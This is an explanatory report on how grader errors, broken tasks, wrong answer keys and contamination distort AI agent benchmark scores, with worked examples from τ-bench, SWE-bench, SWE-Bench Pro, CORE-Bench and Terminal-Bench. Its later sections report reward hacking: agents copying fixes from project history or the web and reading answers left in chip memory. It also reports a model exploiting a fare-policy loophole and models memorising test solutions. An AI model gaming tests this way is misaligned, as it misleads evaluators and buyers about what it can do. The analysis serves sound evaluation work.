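In a follow-up published in June 2026, the institutes in Singapore and South Korea found much closer agreement between the judge and human reviewers. Baek and colleagues tested three agents on 12 office tasks, such as onboarding an employee or handling a refund, and the reviewers checked a tenth of the trials. They agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, written to be as factual as possible. For instance, the judge had to decide whether any email disclosed an API key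 (a kind of password for software), rather than "sensitive information".

Baek and colleagues conclude that a judge model can be highly effective when its criteria are narrow and factual. Such criteria may partly explain the closer agreement, but the tasks also differed from those in the first exercise, and the judge model may have differed too. In addition, the reviewers were checking whether the judge had applied the rubric correctly, which may produce more agreement than grading from scratch.

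Agreement on individual criteria also overstates agreement on whole trials. In Singapore's sample, the judge and the reviewers disagreed on only 3 of 408 criteria, but they agreed on every criterion in just 91.7% of trials. That is about the rate expected if disagreements were independent, since trials averaged about 11 criteria and (405/408)^11 is about 0.92. A disagreement on one criterion doesn't always change the overall verdict, because the trial may have failed for another reason. But under all-or-nothing grading, adding criteria makes it more likely that good work will be wrongly failed.

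Some disagreements were about whether the agent had been tested. In one case, an agent had to summarise a set of software issues and leave out any secrets they contained. It read only the titles, so it never saw the secrets. The judge called this an "effective protective measure" and passed the agent on safety. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable, because the agent had never had to decide what to leave out.

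### Calibrating a judge

Teams calibrate a judge by measuring its errors against human labels, then reducing those errors. Experts first label a sample of trials without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team then counts false passes and false fails separately, reads the transcripts of trials where the judge and the experts disagreed, and revises the rubric. It should measure the final error rates on new trials, because the revised rubric will look more accurate than it is on the sample used to revise it.

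Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each part of the rubric and letting it answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information to decide. The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. The first version of Seah and colleagues' instructions listed only ways to fail, and the judge raised failure flags on some successful trials. They rewrote the instructions to define passes too.

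The sample needs enough passes and failures. Suppose the invoice agent's vendor has experts recheck all 36 failures and a random 40 of the 164 passes, and they overturn 3 of the failures and 4 of the passes. If one in ten of all 164 passes is also false, the agent did 164 × 0.9 + 3 = 150.6 of the 200 trials correctly, or about 75%. The grader's Se is then 0.98 and its Sp is 0.67, close to the lenient grader in the table.

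This method corrects the score without using error rates from a different set of tasks. However, 40 passes is a small sample. Four errors in 40 are compatible with a false-pass share from 4% to 23%, which puts the true pass rate between about 65% and 80%. The vendor would also need new labels for the next version of the agent, which might make mistakes that the judge is more likely to miss.

### CORE-Bench and the rise from 42% to 95%

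Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%, mostly because of a change of harness and partly because of grading fixes. The model first scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's standard harness. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, then ran it in Claude Code, a less constrained harness, and it scored 78% under the original grading. The team then checked the failures by hand. It marked the model's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task, whose dataset was no longer online, which brought the score to 95%.

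The change of harness therefore accounts for about 36 of the 53 points, and the corrections for about 17. However, Claude Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, scoring 42% compared with 51% in CORE-Agent. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually validated score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so comparing its 95% with the other entries is unfair to them. Under the original grading, that entry still comes first with 78%, and the runner-up has 62%.

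The percentages correspond to 45 tasks before the removal and 44 after it. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code failed ten tasks before the corrections, and only two of these remained failures afterwards, so one of the nine affected tasks must already have counted as a pass. The share of wrong failures is far larger than the 15% in Dong and colleagues' audit.

Kapoor explains that grading errors were hard to see when the team built the benchmark because the best agents scored around 20%. Opus 4.5 often solved a task by a valid method that the team hadn't expected, and the grader rejected it. This conflicts with the formula's assumption that a grader is equally accurate for every agent. As agents improve, they may genuinely fail fewer tasks and find more correct answers that the grader doesn't recognise, so false failures would make up a larger share of all recorded failures.

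### A booking that failed for helping the customer

Sometimes it isn't clear whether the agent or the grader was wrong. Some of τ²-bench's airline tasks tested the ban on changing basic economy tickets, and the grader counted only a refusal as correct. But the policy allowed customers to upgrade their cabin, and tickets in higher cabins could be changed, so Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer and then changed the flight, and the grader failed it.

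Anthropic writes in its guide to testing agents that the model found a better solution for the user. But in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which documents the model's testing, it describes the same behaviour as exploiting a loophole to reach an outcome that the policy was designed to prevent. A customer would probably prefer the first description and an airline the second. The model stopped using the loophole when Anthropic stated in the policy that changes were not allowed by any route, so the ambiguity came at least partly from the task's wording.

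Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which fixed this and several other problems.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tied on the original tasks, but Opus 4.5 led by about ten points on the corrected ones. Correcting the tasks also eliminated Sonnet 4.5's seven-point lead over Opus 4.1. The faults had lowered the three models' scores by different amounts, so applying the same correction to every original score would not have produced the right ranking. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

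### When the steps are part of the job

Anthropic advises testers to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. This is good advice for the CORE-Bench tasks, where any sound method of reproducing a result should count, but it works less well for refunds. Anthropic's example of a refund test requires the agent to call an identity-verification tool. An agent that skipped this check and happened to pay the right person would leave the same refund in the database, but no company would want its agent to skip the check. Seah and colleagues concluded that the transcript matters as much as the outcome.

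Baek and colleagues scored task completion and safe data handling separately, and their results show how much an outcome grader can miss. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded confidential details about the supplier. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every correctness criterion in every trial, but neither met all the safety criteria in any trial. A grader that checked only for a correct delivery update would have given both models 100%. Some safety lapses show up in what the agent sends, such as an email that names a supplier. Others, such as opening records the task didn't require, appear only in the log.

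A grader can reasonably require a step only if the person responsible for the work would reject a correct result because the agent had skipped it. An agent that pays invoices, for example, may open its documents in any order, but it must confirm a new bank account before paying into it. The grader can check that the agent did so without prescribing the other steps. If it required a fixed sequence of tool calls, it would fail agents that did the same work in a different order.

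The log can show that the agent opened a purchase order, but not that it compared the order with the invoice. An agent that never compares them still passes every routine invoice, and the error shows up only on invoices that don't match their orders. Some steps, such as a manager's approval for large payments, are required even when the invoice is correct, so the grader has to check the record of those steps.

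## What do mistakes in the task specification do to the score?

Correcting for a grader's errors doesn't correct for mistakes in the task itself. Suppose an instruction doesn't say which of two cost centres the invoice agent should charge, but the answer key lists only one. Even if the grader compares the ledger with the key perfectly, the result will show little about the agent.

The task specification consists of the instruction, the policy documents and the state of the environment, which together define what the agent should do. Testers make mistakes in all of these, and in the answer keys and tests that are supposed to match them.

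### Which mistakes lower the score and which raise it

| Mistake | Example for the invoice agent | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The instruction doesn't name the cost centre, and the grader accepts only one | Lowers it and adds luck |
| Contradictory policy | One page allows payments up to $5,000 without approval, another up to $10,000 | Lowers it for agents that follow the "wrong" page |
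| Wrong answer key | The stored amount leaves out tax | Lowers it, but passes agents that make the same error |
| One accepted path where several are valid | Either of two managers may receive a discrepancy, and the grader accepts only one | Lowers it |
| Test stricter than the request | The grader requires a memo line that nobody asked for | Lowers it |
| Test laxer than the request | The grader checks that an entry exists but not the amount | Raises it |
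| Environment that blocks the task | The purchase order is missing from the simulated archive | Usually lowers it |

Most of these mistakes make a score too low. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work done from a command line, has had several of them. Anthropic describes one task that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. According to the release notes from Terminal-Bench (2026), another task required a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for the output of Spark SQL, a different database language.

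Lax tests are harder to notice than impossible tasks. A team reads the transcript of a failed trial to find out what went wrong, but it has less reason to read a pass. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a frontier model never passes it in many trials. This catches impossible tasks but misses lax tests, which instead produce a suspiciously high pass rate that a team may not question.

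A broken environment can also raise a score. In one Terminal-Bench typesetting task, a faulty build left the grader without the reference material it needed, so it passed work it should have failed. When Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues repaired the task (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026), the average pass rate across agents fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although the benchmark's developers had put the tasks through human review, checks by language models and attempts to cheat the tests before release. Some tasks had more than one problem. In 12 tasks, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a web page. In 16, the instruction didn't match the tests. In 8, the environment caused the problem, often by providing too little memory or time.

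### The ceiling on a score

If a share b of the tasks can't be passed by any agent that does the work correctly, the highest score such an agent can reach is 1 − b. More generally, if r is the agent's pass rate on the sound tasks and g its pass rate on the broken ones, then

score = (1 − b) × r + b × g.

Suppose 16 of the invoice agent's 200 tasks are broken, so b is 8%. If no agent can pass those 16, the ceiling is 92%, and the agent's 164 passes all came from the 184 sound tasks. Its pass rate on sound tasks is 164 / 184 = 89%. If instead the tests in all 16 are so lax that every agent passes, only 148 of the passes came from sound tasks, and the rate is 148 / 184 = 80%. With a reported score of 82%, the agent's pass rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 89%. To narrow the range, the vendor has to find out which tasks are broken and whether its agent passed them.

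A ceiling narrows the gaps between agents' scores, as a lenient grader does. If 30% of tasks are impossible, a 10-point gap on the possible tasks shrinks to 7 points overall. Once both agents are close to the ceiling, their scores are nearly the same even if one agent is better.

### Vague instructions and wrong keys in τ-bench

The clearest workplace case is τ-bench, which simulates a shop and an airline. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues reviewed every task by hand for *SABER* (2025), a paper mainly about which of an agent's actions are riskiest. They judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions underspecified. They also found wrong answer keys, and estimated that faults in the data capped scores at about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

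In one underspecified task, the simulated customer has to pay with "the credit card". The customer has two cards on file, and the grader accepts only one. A careful agent will ask which card to use, but the customer's instructions don't specify one, so the model playing the customer has to pick. If it picks each card equally often, a perfect agent passes this task half the time, the same rate as an agent that charges a card at random without asking.

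Yao and colleagues checked their tasks by running agents on them repeatedly. This was a good way to find tasks that agents never passed, but a faulty task that agents pass half the time looks like an ordinary task of medium difficulty.

The delay-certificate task has a worse fault. A customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The airline's policy allows the agent to issue a compensation certificate only after a change or cancellation, so the agent should issue nothing. But the answer key included a certificate for $150, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. Cuadron and colleagues found the same mistake in a second task, with a certificate for $50.

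On tasks like these, agents lose points for following the instructions in the documents. Anthropic reports a similar case at METR, a nonprofit that measures how long and complex a task AI systems can complete. In several of METR's tasks, the agent was instructed to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. Claude models that stopped at the target failed, while models that ignored the instruction and kept optimising got better results. A company that relied on these tasks to choose an agent might have picked the one less inclined to follow instructions.

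Other τ-bench answer keys listed only one outcome where the policy allowed several. A customer could book a flight with no checked bags or with three free ones, but only the booking with no bags counted as correct. In a retail task, the agent could cancel an order as "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake", but only "no longer needed" counted. Grading the final state of the database normally lets an agent take any route, but it doesn't solve this problem because the valid routes end in different states.

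Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, filled in the missing details and ran three models on both versions. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

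GPT-5 came last on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. The three models were originally within six points, or three tasks, of each other, so their order may have been mostly luck. But the corrections raised GPT-5's score by 34 points and Qwen3-Thinking's by 9, a difference too large to dismiss as luck. GPT-5 may follow written policy more closely, which would have lost it more points when the answer keys contradicted the policy. The scores alone can't confirm this.

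The impossible tasks explain only part of the rise. If 30% of the original airline tasks were impossible, GPT-5 passed about 65% of the rest (45.3 / 70). If it had passed the same share of the repaired tasks, it would have scored 65% on the corrected version, about 14 points below its actual score. The extra points probably came from tasks like the credit-card one, which could be passed before, but only with luck. Clearer instructions may also have made some tasks easier than their designers intended.

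These faults carried over into τ²-bench, which kept the old airline and retail tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 70% on its airline tasks, almost exactly the ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues had estimated. For τ³-bench, the project page *tau2 bench* lists more than 75 task fixes across the airline, retail and banking domains, based on Cuadron and colleagues' analysis. The maintainers removed wrong expected actions, clarified instructions, changed impossible constraints and told the simulated customer what to do if its first choice was unavailable.

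A group at Princeton University deleted the faulty tasks instead. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Their faults include wrong passenger details in the answer key, cancellations in the key that the policy forbids, and dates already in the past, which made the requested action impossible. The highest score is 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks, compared with 58.8% on the full set in Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

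Agents must have passed some of the 24 faulty tasks. The top score on the full set, 58.8%, is about 29.4 tasks out of 50, but no agent averaged more than 21.6 of the 26 clean tasks. If both leaderboards cover the same agents, the top scorer passed about eight or more of the faulty tasks. This fits the estimated ceiling of 70%, which implies that about 15 tasks were impossible. An agent could pass the other nine or so faulty tasks despite their faults, or by making the same mistake as the answer key.

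### OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks are especially prone to hidden requirements because of where their tasks come from. SWE-bench takes bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and the grader runs tests from the developers' fix. The developers wrote those tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees.

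In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

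Of the 138 tasks reviewed, about 82 (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the agent had no reason to choose. For example, the tests for a task on pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentioned that name, so a correct fix with a differently named function failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features outside the request. For example, one task described a single issue in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests checked three, because the original fix had resolved all three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

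The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI chose them because a strong model kept failing them, so they should include a far higher share of impossible tasks than the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the flawed share of SWE-bench Verified would be 82 / 500 = 16.4%. That would cap scores at 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The true share could be higher, because the audit excluded the tasks that o3 solved reliably, which is where lax tests would be.

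OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run tests and inspect the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task.

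| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
| Judged flawed | About 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16.4%, if the judgements are right | 27.4% or 34.1% |

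Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading instructions and tests that checked too little of the requested feature. The engineers and the agents differed most on these lax tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. To decide that a test checks too little, a reviewer has to imagine a bad solution that would pass it, so reviewers can easily disagree about how much checking is enough.

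### How a score can exceed its ceiling

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would get only 70% from them, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points would have come from broken tasks, and those tasks can't all be impossible to pass. That minimum depends on which count of broken tasks is right.

| Source of the count | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Least number of broken tasks passed | Points from broken tasks |
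|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI's estimate of 30% | 219 | 512 | 75 | 10.3 |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 | 14.4 |

The third and fourth columns are calculated from the score. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is 587 passes, and any passes beyond the number of sound tasks must come from broken ones. The actual number of broken tasks passed is probably higher, because a model is unlikely to pass every sound task. If 30% of the benchmark were broken and the model passed 85% of the sound tasks, those would contribute 59.5 points to its score. The remaining 20.8 points would come from broken tasks, which means it would have passed 69% of them.

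Lax tests can let an incomplete fix pass, but they can't explain all of the model's passes on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, lax tests were the main problem in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all 69, it must have passed at least 36 other broken tasks to reach 80.3%. By the agents' count, lax tests were the main problem in about 30 tasks, and even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed at least 26 other broken ones.

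Some of those other tasks may have been unfair but not impossible. A model can guess an unstated function name from the naming style of nearby code, or happen to choose the behaviour that the tests check. It may also have memorised the original fix from its training data. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those passes added 6.2 percentage points to its score, and OpenAI took them as a sign of memorisation. The reviewers may also have been wrong about some tasks, so a pass on a supposedly impossible task is at least a reason to look at it again.

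These explanations have different implications for a buyer. Inferring unstated requirements from the surrounding code is a useful skill, but passing because the tests are lax shows very little, and a model that remembers the answer won't have that advantage on the buyer's own code. The 80.3% combines all of these. With 30% of tasks broken, the pass rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% (if the model passed every broken task) to 100%.

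### Many flawed tasks, fewer wrong verdicts

The share of tasks with a flaw can be much larger than the effect on the score. ELT-Bench tests whether agents can build data pipelines, which extract data from several sources, load it into a warehouse and transform it into tables for analysis. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) audited 81 of ELT-Bench's 100 tasks, all of which an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed at the transformation stage. It found at least one error in the benchmark in 67 of them (82.7%).

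Benchmark errors appeared in 67 of the failed tasks, or 82.7%, but the agent had also made genuine mistakes in 55 of them. The other 12 contained only benchmark errors. Of the 660 table columns the grader had rejected, Zanoli and colleagues blamed the benchmark for 218, or 33%. After they corrected the benchmark, the agent's score rose from 22.7% (46 of the 203 required tables correct) to 32.5% (66 tables).

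Most of the faulty rejections (156 columns) were correct answers written differently from the key. One column asked for a country's "GNP growth rate". The agent gave 0.0441 for Aruba, and the key contained 4.41, the same figure as a percentage. Because a table passes only if every column matches, one such difference could fail an otherwise correct table. A more tolerant comparison alone raised the number of passing tables by 15.

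In 30 other columns, the answer key was wrong or impossible to derive. One column was meant to mark posts by "the most influential user" of a website. The key marked only posts by users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th, while users with scores above 87,000 counted as non-influential. Zanoli and colleagues considered writing new keys and asked three engineers to work out all 30 columns independently. On average, two engineers agreed on only 58% of the columns. Zanoli and colleagues deleted the columns because a new key would have been as arbitrary as the old one.

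Zanoli and colleagues left the remaining 32 columns unchanged, although the descriptions were ambiguous. One column was for a football team's wins in "the 2010 season", which could mean 2009/2010, 2010/2011 or the calendar year. They argue that real requests are often unclear and that agents should learn to handle them. Cuadron and colleagues instead filled in the missing details in τ-bench.

Keeping ambiguity in a test makes sense if the agent can address it, for example by asking a simulated colleague, as in HiL-Bench. In ELT-Bench, the agent works alone and the grader accepts only one season, so a sensible guess can fail, and the column mostly measures whether the agent guessed the same season as the person who wrote the answer key. To measure how agents handle unclear requests, a tester could provide someone to ask or accept any reasonable reading that the agent states.

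Like Dong and colleagues' audit, this one covered only failures, so its corrections could only raise the score.

### Repairing tasks and deleting them

When an instruction and its test disagree, a tester can change either one. The AI company Z.ai released its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which it edited the instructions to state what the tests checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. They argue that spelling out the test's requirements gives the agent part of the answer, while loosening the test keeps the task as difficult as its author intended. For office work, the right fix depends on whether the mistake is in the instruction or the test. If a company wants a memo line on every payment, the instruction should say so, and relaxing the test would be wrong.

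Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the tasks before and after the repairs. Using the same agents gives a better estimate of the repairs' effect than comparing published scores from different months. The largest gain was about 12 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The pass rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80%. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were hard and these agents couldn't do them even in their corrected form. Rankings mostly held, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two versions, but some agents moved by up to three places. A buyer could have used either version to tell a very good agent from a poor one, but two close competitors could rank differently depending on the version.

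Deleting broken tasks is quicker than repairing them, but it can introduce its own bias, especially if the team has already seen the results. Suppose a rival to the invoice agent also passed 164 of the 200 tasks. Each agent passed four of the 16 broken tasks, though not the same four, and 160 of the 184 sound ones.

The vendor now reviews its own agent's 36 failures, finds the 12 broken tasks among them and deletes those.

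| | Invoice agent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 tasks | 164 of 200 (82.0%) | 164 of 200 (82.0%) |
| After deleting broken tasks that the invoice agent failed | 164 of 188 (87.2%) | 160 of 188 (85.1%) |
| After deleting all 16 broken tasks | 160 of 184 (87.0%) | 160 of 184 (87.0%) |

Every task the vendor deleted really was broken, but its agent now leads by two points only because of where the vendor looked for broken tasks. It removed the ones that had lowered its own agent's score and kept the four that had lowered only the rival's.

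The bias is larger when reviewers delete sound tasks by mistake. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of passing each of the 20 tasks in which a tool fails, and it passes 10. A reviewer reads the 10 failures and deletes 4 as unfair because the tool's error message was confusing. The tasks the agent passed had the same confusing messages, but nobody reviewed them. The agent's pass rate rises to 10 of 16, or 62.5%, although its chance of recovering from a failing tool is still 50%.

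Deleting faulty tasks can also make a suite easier, even if the reviewers judge every task correctly. Complicated tasks are more prone to mistakes because they have more requirements to leave out and more steps that can break. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 19 were rated hard and only 2 easy. Deleting all 28 would have removed much of the benchmark's hardest work. The same concern applies to Princeton HAL's clean airline set. Its scores are fairer to the agents on the 26 tasks it contains, but they don't measure how an agent would handle correctly written versions of the other 24.

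The effect of correcting tasks can be hard to separate from the effects of other changes to a test. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of its tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. It also added 73 new tasks and moved to different testing software. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with 50% success. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new mix of tasks and random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. Because METR made these revisions together, the figures can't show how much the corrections alone contributed.

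A team can avoid some of this bias by writing down what counts as a broken task before it runs any agent, then applying the same rule to tasks that agents passed and tasks that they failed. Hiding the results from reviewers also helps. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers first judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution, and only then looked at the automated analysis or the transcripts. However, they saw only the 286 tasks that the filter had selected, partly based on how models had performed, so the other 445 could contain undetected broken tasks.

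## Can an agent pass without doing the work?

A lax test is only one of the ways in which an agent can get a pass that it hasn't earned.

| Route to an unearned pass | Example for the invoice agent | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | The ledger should stay unchanged, and the agent never opens the invoice | Run a do-nothing agent on the same tasks |
| Remembering the answer | The tasks and answer key were on a public website when the developer collected the model's training data | Use private or newly written tasks |
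| Finding the answer | The test ledger is a copy of a real one and still holds the clerk's entry for the same invoice | Isolate the environment |
| Satisfying a weak check | The grader confirms that an entry exists, and the agent posts one for the wrong amount | Write stricter tests and review the transcripts of passes |

### Doing nothing

Some of τ-bench's airline tasks contain a request that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The target end state for these tasks is an unchanged database. An agent that looks up the booking, reads the fare rules and refuses will match that state, but so will an agent that never responds. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), compared with the 35% that an agent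 using GPT-4o had scored.

A program that did nothing scored 38%, so GPT-4o's score of 35% was no evidence that it could handle airline bookings. Subtracting 38 points from every score would be too harsh, though, because some of GPT-4o's passes probably came from correctly refusing requests.

The invoice agent's suite could have the same fault. If the grader checked only the ledger, an agent that did nothing would pass the 40 exceptions and the 20 requests it must refuse, or 60 out of 200 (30%). The vendor's agent passed 12 of those 20 requests. The grader prevents a do-nothing agent from passing the exceptions by checking the message queue for a report of the discrepancy. For the refusals, the vendor could require a reply that gives the correct reason, but a judge model or a person would have to assess the wording and would sometimes get it wrong.

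A do-nothing agent costs very little to run because it makes no calls to a model. A random baseline takes more thought because the tester has to decide which options the agent picks from. Random tool calls would rarely pass any invoice task, but a random choice between posting and holding the invoice would pass about half the tasks where those are the only possible outcomes. Graders that search for a phrase also need to be tested with an agent that lists every possible answer. If the grader searches for the right supplier's name, an agent that names all the suppliers will pass.

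### Remembering the answer

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test tasks or their solutions. To check for it in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public software projects, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 was given the description, the original fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to produce details that the other model hadn't been given, and could change its approach after each reply.

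A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed. GPT-5 could have given the answer away in its questions, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaked answers.

All three models had memorised parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix after seeing a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of a task's description and fix when given only its ID number.

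OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated tasks, so nobody can use the probe to correct a score. A model that recites a fix when questioned also doesn't necessarily use it in a trial, although GPT-5.2 seems to have done so at least once. The tests for one task on Django, a framework for building websites, needed a parameter that the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter. If such a probe found nothing, that would be weaker evidence than a recited fix, because a model might benefit from having seen a solution that it can't recite.

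The same probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

Keeping tasks private reduces the risk that an agent passes without doing the work. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks that professionals wrote privately, and trained reviewers grade the work, an approach OpenAI calls resource-intensive. But outsiders can't check private tasks for errors. Cuadron and colleagues could find the wrong answer keys in τ-bench because anyone can read them. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists 132 tasks that are not publicly released, so a buyer who suspects that some are broken can't check them.

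Newly written tasks avoid contamination until somebody publishes them, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones. Suppose the invoice agent scores 82% on a public suite and 74% on a new one. The vendor could run both suites on an older model whose training ended before either existed. If that model also scores eight points lower on the new suite, the new tasks are probably harder. If it scores no lower, contamination is a more likely explanation.

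### Finding the answer in the environment

An agent can pass by finding a solution during the trial, even if it doesn't remember one. Anthropic saw Claude do this by examining the history left by earlier trials. In KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write programs for graphics chips, correct answers remained in the chip's memory, where the agent's program could read them.

SWE-Bench Pro had a larger leak. Its tasks come from changes developers have already made to real projects, and the test environment included each project's full history, even the later change that solved the task. In May 2026, the company Datacurve reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had used this history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Datacurve had a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, to promote.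 But *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that agents did the same in the center's own runs and also searched online for the corrected code.

The most detailed first-hand account is Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. Reward hacking means earning a pass without showing the ability that the task is supposed to measure. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which runs had passed. Claude found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the project's history in 9%. In 63% of the runs that passed, Claude had retrieved the fix.

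Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except for software package downloads. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Open environment | Isolated environment | Difference in points |
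|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer led Opus 4.6 by about three points in the open environment and trailed it by more than four in the isolated one. Cursor has a stake in this subject because it prefers its own private benchmark, but it also published a 20.7-point drop for its own model, which makes the result more credible.

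The drop in score was much smaller than the share of passes that involved retrieval. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's 87.1% score represents about 637 passes, of which about 400 used a retrieved fix. With isolation, it had about 103 fewer passes. If those all came from the 400, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those 400 tasks without looking up the fix. This is a rough estimate, because blocking the internet also removes legitimate help, such as documentation.

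Retrieval may also help explain how scores on SWE-Bench Pro exceeded the ceiling of about 70% implied by OpenAI's audit. An agent that copies the original fix can pass even when the tests require a function name that the task description doesn't mention. Opus 4.8 scored 17 points above the ceiling in the open environment and three points above it in isolation.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, removed its version of SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026. Its version history records the removal without a reason, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes it to models copying solutions from the code history. After DeepSWE replaced the benchmark, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. The leak may not explain the whole change in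 ranking, because DeepSWE also had different tasks.

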